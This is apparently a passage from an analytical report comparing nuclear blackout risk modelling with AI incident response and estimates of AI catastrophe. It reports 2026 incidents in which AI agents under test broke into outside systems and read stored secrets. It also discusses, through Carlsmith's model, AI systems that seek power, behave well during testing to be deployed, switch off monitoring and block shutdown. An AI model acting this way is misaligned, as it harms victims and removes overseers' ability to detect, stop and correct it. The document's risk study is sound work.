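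In 2011 Thomas Popik of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, an American non-profit group, petitioned the NRC to address this risk by requiring spent fuel pools to have long-term cooling and a water supply that would work unattended. The NRC replied in December 2012 that it would consider the issue in its rulemaking, and judged that such storms were not remote compared with other hazards that plants must withstand. In 2019 it adopted a rule requiring plants to have strategies for cooling the reactor and the pool after losing all AC power, and for getting outside help for as long as they need it.

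The rule doesn't require the unattended systems that Popik requested. Plants can instead rely on staff with portable pumps, backed by equipment from two national centres. The disagreement is about how much credit to give this mitigation.

There is a good case for giving it substantial credit, because a megawatt of heat boils away only about 27 litres of water a minute. A small pump can replace that, and staff have days to connect one. But a continental blackout could interrupt fuel deliveries, communications and staffing at dozens of plants for months. The national centres were also set up in response to Fukushima, where one site needed help, whereas a solar storm might leave many sites needing the same equipment.

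If a storm causes a months-long outage once in 200 years, keeping the frequency of fuel damage below 1E-5 a year requires mitigation to fail less than 0.2% of the time, which is demanding for work that people must keep up for months. If such an outage happens once in 10,000 years, a failure probability of 10% would be enough. Analysts therefore have to judge the credit for mitigation together with the storm frequency, and they should give less credit if the same storm cuts off supplies to every plant in the region.

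### Testing a fixed outage without a probability

In a stress test, analysts assume a severe outage and calculate how long the plant can cope, so they don't need to estimate the tail. After Fukushima, European regulators asked operators to assume the successive loss of their plants' power supplies, however unlikely. They also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and that light portable equipment could arrive only after 24 hours. EDF's three-day blackout scenario is another test of this kind.

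The result is a time to damage and a list of what fails first. Miyasaka describes an American calculation for the Peach Bottom plant in which battery-supported cooling lasted 6 hours. The water fell to the top of the fuel after 15 to 17 hours, and melting began about 2 hours later. An analyst can conclude from these times, without a recovery curve, that the plant would need another source of cooling during a one-day blackout.

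Stress tests can also reveal what nuclear engineers call a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. At Fukushima, a flood that stopped just below the electrical rooms might have done little damage, while a slightly higher one could disable everything in them. Averaging over possible floods can hide such a threshold.

The main objection is that a stress test doesn't estimate how often an event will happen, so it can't show whether the money spent on surviving a three-day blackout would prevent more harm if spent elsewhere. Okamoto argues that countermeasures should reflect the probability and risk of each event, and warns that excessive caution can do more harm. He thinks it unreasonable to install permanent equipment to prevent the simultaneous loss of all power panels, and prefers temporary cables, ways to recharge the batteries and regular training.

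The choice of duration can also hide a judgement about probability. Japan's fixed-duration test assumed a 30-minute blackout because power was expected to return quickly. Plants could pass it and still be unprepared for a blackout lasting a day.

An analyst can reduce this problem by lengthening the assumed outage until the plant fails, instead of stopping at a prescribed duration. The analyst should also assume the loss of whatever the initiating event would destroy. For a flood, that might mean no generators, no basement panels and no road access for the first day. If the plant fails after 30 hours under those conditions, the reviewer can ask which credible floods would keep help away for longer than that, and how often they happen.

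## Detection, shutdown and repair times in AI incidents

Analysts of blackouts at nuclear plants have 189 dated losses of offsite power to work with, but there are only a few usable dates from the 2026 incidents in which AI systems did harm outside their developers' control. The best documented case involves agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

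### Five points on the clock

An incident timeline needs five dates:

- **Start:** the harmful activity begins.
- **Detection:** a person notices the first sign of it, or a monitoring tool raises an alert.
- **Stop:** the harmful activity ceases, whatever ended it.
- **Repair:** engineers have fixed the weakness and restored the damaged systems.
- **Notification:** the developer tells the victim, an authority or the public.

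Time to stop runs from the start of an incident until it stops, so it includes the time needed to notice the incident. It corresponds to recovery time in a blackout, except that a blackout is obvious immediately, while a misbehaving model can go unnoticed for weeks. The five dates can also fall in a different order. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*, proposes definitions for a related problem, in which a model's answers go wrong without an error message. The document is one person's draft, not a standard. It has a term for the start of an incident but does not treat the start as measurable, because operators have often deleted the necessary records before they learn of the incident. If an operator first hears of an incident from a user or another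 company, Gaikwad would record the detection time as absent. Readers comparing reports may also need to check what each means by "notification", which Gaikwad uses for the moment the information reaches the operator.

### Incidents from 2026

The dates in this table come from the developers' own disclosures.

| Incident | Start | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
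| Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations | April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public | 13 to 17 weeks |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents took over an internal software server | 26 June | 27 June (first alert), 5 July (takeover recognised) | 6 July, to the software's maker | 10 days |
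| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 9 days |

The last column combines the time taken to notice an incident, investigate it and decide whom to tell. It therefore gives only an upper limit on the time to detection, and it doesn't show how long the incident took to stop. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

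For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has published times to the minute, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Stolen credentials are available to other agents |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to other unusual activity by its agents |
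| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same model family |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's own monitoring had caught the intrusion, but that it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected.

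The attack had mostly ended by then, partly by luck. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an unexpected external process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

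The time to stop depends on which event is treated as the stop. Measured from the first theft of data, many of the agents stopped after 21 hours, Hugging Face locked out the others after 44 to 67 hours, and OpenAI began ending its tests after 8.5 days. An estimate of the harm to Hugging Face should use the 44 to 67 hours. An estimate of how fast a developer stops its own agents should use the 8.5 days and exclude the accidental shutdown on 12 July, because nobody can rely on such an accident happening again.

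The choice of when an incident starts can also vary. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the intrusion's length as four and a half days because Hugging Face's timeline includes the agents' preparations from 9 July.

### Early alerts and a repair that did not last

Slow detection explains only part of the delay. In the June incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. They recognised the takeover on 5 July, after the server had crashed. A model that used the date of the first alert and assumed a prompt shutdown would have been wrong by eight days.

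Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission by about 26 May. In human reliability analysis terms, the response was weakest at the decision stage. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it plans to specify who can decide to pause or end a test.

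The June incident also shows that repair time alone is an incomplete measure. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident on 5 July, but less than two days later agents had regained internet access through that server. A table of repair times would show only the quick repair, so an analyst should also record how long the repair lasted. George-Williams and colleagues counted second blackouts for the same reason.

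Harm can continue after an alert. On 19 July, OpenAI made the first shutdowns about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

METR's investigation drew on about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, but it did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the times at which OpenAI noticed and acted come only from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI and Hugging Face have also revised their early statements. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes changes to the description of what the agents were looking for and to the list of outside accounts they used. Anyone compiling durations should therefore record which version of a statement each date came from.

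### What a longer time to stop costs

Some harm, such as an agent reading a confidential file, is complete almost at once, and stopping the agent later does not undo it. At Hugging Face, other agents had the first stolen credentials 26 minutes after the first data theft, sooner than most human teams could have responded. Replacing the credentials could still limit what the agents did with them.

Some harm builds up as long as the activity continues. An offline service loses roughly the same amount of business each hour. Harm can accelerate if agents use each system they enter to reach more systems, or if they recruit other agents.

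Suppose an incident could end after 1 day or after 9 days. These are roughly the times at which many of the agents stopped by accident and at which OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. If harm accrues at a constant rate, the longer incident does 9 times as much. If the rate starts small and doubles every two days, the total harm after t days is proportional to

2^(t/2) − 1

This gives 0.41 after 1 day and 21.6 after 9 days, a ratio of about 52. The table gives the ratio for other patterns.

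| How harm accumulates | Harm after 9 days compared with 1 day |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 1 |
| Quickly, with 63% of the possible harm done in the first day | 1.6 |
| At a constant rate | 9 |
| At a rate that doubles every 4 days | 20 |
| At a rate that doubles every 2 days | 52 |
| At a rate that doubles every day | 511 |

The ratio of 52 assumes that growth continues unchanged for all nine days, that nobody limits the damage in that time, and that the harm ends as soon as the agents stop. It also assumes that the rate of harm doubles every two days. If the total harm did so instead, the ratio would be 16.

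When harm accelerates, the average time to stop an incident is a poor input to a risk assessment. If an incident is equally likely to last 1 day or 9, and the rate of harm doubles every two days, the average harm is 2.4 times the harm from an incident lasting the average 5 days. The same convexity makes an average battery life misleading in a blackout model. If times to stop follow a lognormal distribution, as outage times often do, and harm grows exponentially without a limit, the expected harm is infinite, however short the median time to stop. The analyst therefore has to set a limit on the harm, based on something like the number of agents running or the number of systems they could reach.

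The attack on Hugging Face did not follow a steady exponential. According to noze, the company reconstructed these numbers of actions by the agents:

| Day | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

METR found that during 11 July the share of active agents on their message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. After that, few agents were left to recruit. Activity then fell because many agents had stopped running, so the daily counts do not show how the attack would have developed if they had continued.

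The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. The agents downloaded private source code on 13 July, the day with the fewest actions. If all the agents had stopped at 01:30 on 12 July, that code would have stayed private. But the damage to customers appears to have been limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the customer content the agents accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass.

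### Outages of public AI services

There is far more data on chatbot outages than on attacks by agents. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers all 542 incident reports, across eight services, on the public status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident was 1.32 hours for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude. A few long incidents raised the means to 3.64 and 3.16 hours.

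| Incident lasted longer than | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 63% | 77% |
| 3 hours | 26% | 17% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 24 hours | 6.0% | 7.7% | 5.7% |

About four in five of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents still open after 10 hours lasted more than a day, whereas a lognormal curve with ChatGPT's median and mean predicts only about one in four. The comparison is rough because the table covers all of OpenAI's services, but like the power data, it is a reason to be cautious about long outages. The data also include incidents of every severity, so engineers may have left some minor faults open for days.

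The recorded times start when the company posts that it is investigating, so they exclude the time it took to notice the problem. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints rose at about 17:30, the investigation began at 17:56, and the company declared the problem resolved at 20:56. The recorded time is 3 hours, but users had trouble for nearly three and a half hours.

Recorded recovery times can also be too long. For ChatGPT, checking that a fix had worked took up 68% of the average resolution time, so many users probably had service back before the recorded end of the incident.

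Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took 72% longer on average to mitigate than incidents in its other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The study used Microsoft's internal records to compare hundreds of thousands of AI incidents with an equal number of others, from June 2020 to February 2024. Microsoft does not allow publication of the actual hours. People, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. One likely reason for the longer mitigation times is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Another is that engineers often had to pass an incident from team to team.

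Chen and colleagues also found that engineers under time pressure often stopped a problem by going back to an earlier version and left the proper repair for later. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents studied in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code.

None of these durations should be used as the time to stop a misbehaving agent. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. All four are failures to deliver a working service, which customers usually notice quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were running on a service that worked. The outage data are useful for estimating the cost of downtime and give a rough idea of how fast engineers act once they know about a problem.

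### Where loss models put time

Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks typically treat risk as a product:

expected annual loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × loss per successful attack

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published cyber risk models with these four factors. None of them is a duration, so response time can affect the result only through the probability of success and the loss. Patching affects the probability of success, because an attack often works only if the attacker finds a weakness before the defender fixes it. Downtime and slow detection affect the loss.

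If a model contains only an average loss per attack, a reviewer cannot test how its results depend on the assumed recovery time. Suppose an attack costs $1 million plus $0.5 million for each day of downtime. The loss is $1.5 million if the victim recovers in one day and $5.5 million, or 3.7 times as much, if recovery takes nine days.

An average loss calculated from past attacks reflects how quickly defenders responded to them. A modeller who then increases the number of attacks, to represent more capable AI, assumes that defenders will respond to each one as quickly as before. But a response team facing several attacks at once will probably be slower, as a plant crew with two jobs would be. To test the effect of slower responses, an analyst has to split the loss into a fixed part and a part that depends on time. A count of incidents per year is even less informative because it doesn't include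 durations.

Insurers' scenarios for cloud outages, by contrast, state the duration. *Cloud Down*, a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, estimated the losses if a leading cloud provider went offline for three to six days. As in a nuclear stress test, the report assumes the duration and does not assign it a probability.

Insurance terms can make the result very sensitive to that assumption. Policies that cover lost business often pay only for outages longer than a waiting period. On the lognormal curve for ChatGPT, about 8% of incidents last longer than 10 hours. If every incident lasted twice as long, the share would be 17%, and claims on a policy with a 10-hour waiting period would more than double.

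### Missing incidents and legal deadlines

Recorded detection times tend to be too short because they leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose incidents begin at a steady rate and their detection times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days. A researcher who collects every known incident that began in the past 120 days will miss 43% of the incidents from that period because they are still undetected. The average detection time for the rest will be 29 days, less than half the true average. Incidents that are never discovered would add to the error.

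Publicity can bias the record the other way. Developers have little reason to publish a detailed report on an agent that they stopped within a minute, so the published cases may be unusually long. With so few incidents, an analyst cannot tell which bias is larger. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. Such searches would help compare the two biases by counting cases that nobody noticed at the time.

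Legal reporting deadlines are weak evidence about response times. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Both periods begin when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so a company that took three months to notice an incident and reported it the next day would still meet the deadline.

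The reporting deadlines do not measure shutdown or repair times either. A company can report an incident that is still going on, or stop one within an hour and report it two weeks later. An analyst therefore cannot use a 72-hour deadline as an estimate of the time taken to stop an incident. Reports made under these laws could become useful data if they gave the dates on which the harmful activity started, was discovered and ended.

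## Assumptions about correction and recovery in estimates of AI catastrophe

An estimate of AI catastrophe includes an assumption about correction, meaning human action that halts or reverses an AI failure before its harm becomes permanent, because a failure becomes a catastrophe only if correction doesn't happen in time. Testing that assumption requires finding where it enters the estimate and changing it while holding everything else fixed. Some published estimates allow this, but many don't.

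### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith splits one route to catastrophe into six steps. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Since power helps with many goals, such a system might seek it against its makers' wishes.

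Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. *AI probability trees*, an online summary with an interactive version of the calculation, lists these figures from Carlsmith. The last column shows the overall result if the step in that row were certain.

| Step | Probability | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 0.65 | 7.9% |
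| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 6.4% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 0.65 | 7.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.4% |

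The published total is correct:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

Correction enters mainly at the fifth step, which concerns whether people regain control after AI systems have done enormous damage. Carlsmith's chapter on correction covers the speed of AI progress, "warning shots" (smaller failures that alert people to the danger), competition for power and corrective feedback loops. Carlsmith combines all of these into a single probability, 0.40, that people fail to regain control. If it were 0.1, the total probability of catastrophe would be 1.3%, and if it were 0.9, the total would be 11.6%.

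The estimate is a product of six factors, so halving any one of them halves the total to 2.6%. The ninefold range therefore does not make correction the most important assumption. An assumption matters more than the others only if the evidence supports a wider range for it, or if changing it also changes other factors.

No probability can exceed 1, which limits how far each step can raise the total. The last column of the table gives each step's maximum effect, and dividing it by 5.1% gives the same ratio as the risk achievement worth in a nuclear assessment. Someone who thinks correction would certainly fail can multiply the total by at most 2.5 by changing the fifth step, while someone confident in correction can lower it almost to zero.

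### When the steps depend on each other

Carlsmith makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so it is correct to multiply them. A reader who changes one figure can easily end up with probabilities that are no longer conditional in this way.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the third and fifth steps each have a probability of 0.6 if it is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Each step averages 0.4, and multiplying those averages gives 0.16, but the correct figure is the average of the two products, 0.20, which raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Scenarios that reach the fifth step are more likely to involve fast progress, so correction is less likely to succeed in them than on average. Floods have a similar effect in a blackout model, since they cause few of the outages but many of the blackouts.

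The effect on a range is much larger. If the third and fifth steps vary together from 0.1 to 0.9, the total rises from 0.3% to 26%.

### Putting a duration behind the 40%

The interactive tree is useful for trying out a different probability of failed correction, but it doesn't show how much an extra month of warning would help, because the 0.40 estimate doesn't specify a length of time.

As an illustration, treat the fifth step as a race:

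P(correction fails) = P(T_stop > T_deadline)

Here T_stop is the time people need to notice the failure and halt it, and T_deadline is the time after which they can no longer regain control. We assume the ratio of the two times is lognormal with spread σ, and choose the medians so that the probability is 0.40. The table shows how the overall estimate of 5.1% changes with the deadline.

| Deadline | Total, σ = 0.5 | Total, σ = 1.5 |
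|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| Baseline | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Twice as long | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Both columns fit the published figure of 0.40 equally well, so we can't tell from that figure which is closer to the truth. Doubling the time available removes nearly 90% of the risk in the first column and about 40% in the second.

Some failures might also be impossible to correct, for example because people never notice them. If 30% of failures were uncorrectable, the total could not fall below 3.9% even if people corrected the rest instantly. An analyst would have to estimate this share separately, just as a flood that destroys the power panels needs its own branch with no credit for quick repair.

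The fifth step also has to cover every dangerous failure up to 2070. Carlsmith notes that small risks can accumulate across many developers and systems, even if no single one causes the catastrophe. Suppose there are 20 separate failures, any of which could lead to disempowerment if uncorrected. To keep the probability of at least one uncorrected failure at 0.40, people would need a 97.5% chance of correcting each one. With 100 failures, they would need 99.5%. This assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody learns from them. The optimistic case for warning shots is that an early failure would lead to better safeguards, making later ones easier to stop.

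### The revision and the critics

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new probabilities for the individual steps. If only the fifth step had changed, it would have had to rise from 0.40 to at least 0.78. Raising each of the first five steps by about a seventh would have the same effect. Readers therefore can't tell whether he had become more pessimistic about correction or about something else.

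Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that the structure of the calculation may bias people towards low estimates, because it focuses on how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than on how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland compares this to a concern raised by Nate Soares, another reviewer, that it might be more natural to describe the risk as a set of alternative routes than as a chain of events that must all happen.

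The choice of framing can greatly change a person's estimate, even when no single probability seems extreme. If catastrophe requires six events, each with a probability of 0.6, its chance is 5%. If safety instead requires six successes, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

Lifland's objection is a good reason to estimate the risk both ways, but it doesn't show that 5% is wrong, because the two framings must agree if someone describes the same events and assigns consistent probabilities. The second framing makes it easier to see that correction requires more than stopping one dangerous system if someone else can build another the following year.

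A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online discussion of the estimate, pointed out that 5% implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this far too high. The 95% covers only disasters caused by power-seeking AI, since Carlsmith leaves out other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It includes considerable confidence in correction. On his figures, even after AI systems have sought power and done great damage, humanity has a 60% chance of keeping or regaining control.

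### What "unrecoverable" means

Some definitions of catastrophe include a judgement about recovery. Carlsmith takes his from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's three kinds are extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

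The word "permanently" in the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument excludes cases in which humanity recovers. The 0.95 in the sixth step is therefore the chance that a disempowerment already assumed to be permanent also destroys humanity's potential, not an estimate of how likely humanity is to recover. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the argument and keeps the same condition.

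The forecast is hard to check because its fifth step requires a permanent loss of control. If humanity lost control in 2065 and regained it in 2090, the fifth step would not have happened, but an observer in 2070 could not yet know that.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, defined a catastrophe in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted the population falling below 5,000 as extinction. Under this definition of catastrophe, later recovery doesn't affect whether one happened.

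The five-year window also makes the forecast depend on how quickly people die. If a disaster killed 1.5% of the original population every year for eight years, the total would be 12%, but no five-year period would exceed 7.5%, so the tournament would not count it as a catastrophe. A response that slowed the deaths without preventing any could therefore lower the forecast probability.

The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by the end of the century and 3% for extinction caused by AI. For superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, the medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median suggests that a catastrophe would lead to extinction roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two medians isn't the median of each person's ratio. It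 also doesn't show how often the world would recover, because humanity would not count as extinct if 6,000 people survived with no prospect of rebuilding.

### Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery because civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world and survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and metal they could salvage from ruined cities. This optimism is reflected in his estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in that time were 10%, his estimate would imply that humanity's potential survives 99% of such wars.

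In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that people have used up much of the easily accessible fossil fuel that powered the first industrial revolution. Survivors of a collapse might rebuild farming and towns but find it much harder to industrialise again. The historical cases are also weak evidence about a global collapse, because societies that failed in the past usually had functioning neighbours.

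The time needed to recover may matter less than whether recovery is possible at all. Ord estimates that natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes cause an existential catastrophe about once in 10,000 centuries. If those were the only threat during rebuilding, the chance of one arriving first would be:

| Time needed to rebuild | Chance of a natural existential catastrophe first |
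|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 10% |

Increasing the recovery time from 1,000 to 10,000 years adds only about one percentage point to the risk, whereas a 5% chance that industry could never restart would add five. The table probably understates the effect of a slow recovery, because smaller populations might be more vulnerable than Ord's estimate for humanity today suggests.

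These estimates should not be applied to an AI takeover without further argument. Survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would face shortages, bad weather and conflict with each other, but after a takeover, the AI systems that caused the disaster might still be running and working to keep people from regaining control.

### How PRA for AI records assumptions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear method more directly. Assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and write step-by-step scenarios leading to harm for each. They then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

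For each scenario, assessors must record in an entry log their key assumptions and the justification for them, the quality of the evidence, and how sensitive the result is to changes in critical assumptions. An assumption such as "the operator will shut the system down within a day" would belong in this log, where a reviewer could challenge it.

The severity and likelihood tables do not prompt the assessor to make that assumption explicit, and neither has a field for how long an incident takes to stop or whether its harm is reversible. The only duration in the severity table applies to job losses, which count if people are out of work for at least a year. Assessors also choose a period for the whole assessment, such as one year or five, but this is the window in which a scenario may occur, much like a mission time.

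The examples for assessors include both ideas. One level-4 example describes a system that causes devastating cyberattacks worldwide before someone terminates it. A level-5 example describes a system that is difficult to stop, and a level-6 example describes one that robustly disempowers humanity. An assessor choosing between these levels is partly making a judgement about correction, but the score shows only the resulting severity.

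The example formula for likelihood has the same gap. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. An assessor could add a fourth factor:

P(scenario) = P(capability) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm starts | misuse) × P(not stopped in time | harm starts)

Suppose the first three probabilities multiply to 0.01. The scenario then has a probability of 0.003 if responders fail to stop the harm in time in 30% of cases, and 0.006 if they fail in 60%. Each likelihood level covers a factor of ten, so both values fall in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk level doesn't change. The scenario would move down a band only if the failure rate dropped below 10%.

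Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision, which is reasonable for events that have never happened. But with wide bands, a large improvement in response time may not change the score. The headline figure is even less sensitive because it is the highest risk level of any scenario. If faster shutdown lowers one scenario from 7 to 5 while another stays at 7, the headline figure stays at 7. Comparing the underlying probabilities in the log is therefore a better way to test the effect of response time.

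(The severity table also seems to contain two misprints. Its damage thresholds equal $10 million per death at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, which would make the level-4 threshold $400 billion, but the table has $40 billion. The threshold for job losses falls from 12 million at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5.)

The framework is still at an early stage. PRA for AI released the workbook as an alpha version in November 2024, according to the project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. Wisakanto and colleagues say they plan to publish case studies, which would be a good place to test an assumed shutdown time.

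### Response times in pandemic estimates

Pandemic research is a promising source of explicit response times, because epidemiologists routinely model when a vaccine or other countermeasure arrives. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimated that having a vaccine within 100 days would have averted about 8.3 million deaths. The first authorised Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome. The study treats the time to a countermeasure as an input that the modeller can change, though it isn't about AI.

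Forecasts of AI-enabled pandemics can leave out recovery time. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4%. Both measures make it harder to start an epidemic, so the figures show how sensitive the forecast is to prevention, but not how it would change with a faster vaccine or earlier detection.

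That effect could be large. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections, doubles every week and kills 1% of the people infected. If a response stops all new infections after 100 days, about 20,000 people die. If it takes 130 days, about 390,000 die. The 30-day delay multiplies the deaths by almost 20 and takes the outbreak past the 100,000 threshold. The example exaggerates the growth, because real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but it shows how a forecast of "more than 100,000 deaths" can depend on an unstated response time.

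The cyber risk models discussed earlier also hold defences constant as the attackers' AI improves. If AI helped defenders find and fix weaknesses faster, the models would overstate the increase in risk.

### Timelines and alignment difficulty

Besides correction, the main candidates for the most important assumption are how soon people build dangerous systems (timelines) and how hard it is to make those systems pursue what their developers intend (alignment).

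Timelines affect the first step of Carlsmith's calculation, and replacing that step's probability of 0.65 with 1 raises the total only to 7.9%. Alignment difficulty most directly affects the third step. That step has the same probability as the fifth, so varying it from 0.1 to 0.9 also moves the total from 1.3% to 11.6%. Counting only direct effects, alignment difficulty and correction affect the total equally, and both can raise it further than timelines can.

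This ranking depends on the 2070 horizon. In a forecast for 2035, one person might give the first step a probability of 0.1 and another 0.8, an eightfold difference. Timelines could then easily be the largest source of disagreement.

Timelines also affect the other steps. If powerful systems arrive sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to align them, and governments less time to prepare a response. If a forecaster raises the first step from 0.65 to 0.90, and for these reasons raises the third and fifth from 0.40 to 0.50, the total becomes 11.1%. The earlier arrival directly multiplies the risk by 1.4, and the lost preparation time by a further 1.6.

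Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals would have reason to behave well during testing so that people would deploy it. People might then not respond until it had gained access to money, computers or infrastructure. A failure of alignment could therefore both shorten the time available for correction and delay detection of the problem.

The six published figures therefore do not support a general ranking of the three assumptions. For a long horizon, a reviewer should probably start by varying alignment difficulty and correction together. For a short horizon, the date at which dangerous systems become possible deserves the same attention.

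### How far the nuclear comparison goes

A station blackout and a loss of control over AI are most similar in structure, because in both cases people must act before a deadline. In the AI case, they must stop the system before it can prevent them from doing so. A single cause can both shorten the deadline and slow the response, as a flood can at a nuclear plant. For example, an AI system that has broken into a company's network might also be able to switch off its monitoring.

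Questioning assumed recovery times is also useful in estimates of AI catastrophe. Japan's 30-minute blackout assumption lasted for decades, and the belief that someone would turn off a dangerous AI system could last as long.

The data are far weaker for AI than for power outages. None of the 2026 incidents came close to the damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. An analyst could fit a curve to their durations, but it would be almost useless for estimating how long people would need to stop a much more capable system.

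AI estimates also lack an agreed deadline for recovery. Nuclear engineers can calculate when water will fall below the top of the fuel, and although their answers vary by hours, they are estimating the same physical event. No comparable calculation exists for when humanity could no longer regain control of AI. That point might depend on how many copies of a system exist, what they can access and how much the economy relies on them.

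AI systems also change over time. Past failure rates are a fair guide for a plant's pumps and batteries because this equipment stays much the same from year to year. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They also note that analysts can divide a power supply into components with known failure rates but cannot easily do this with an AI model.

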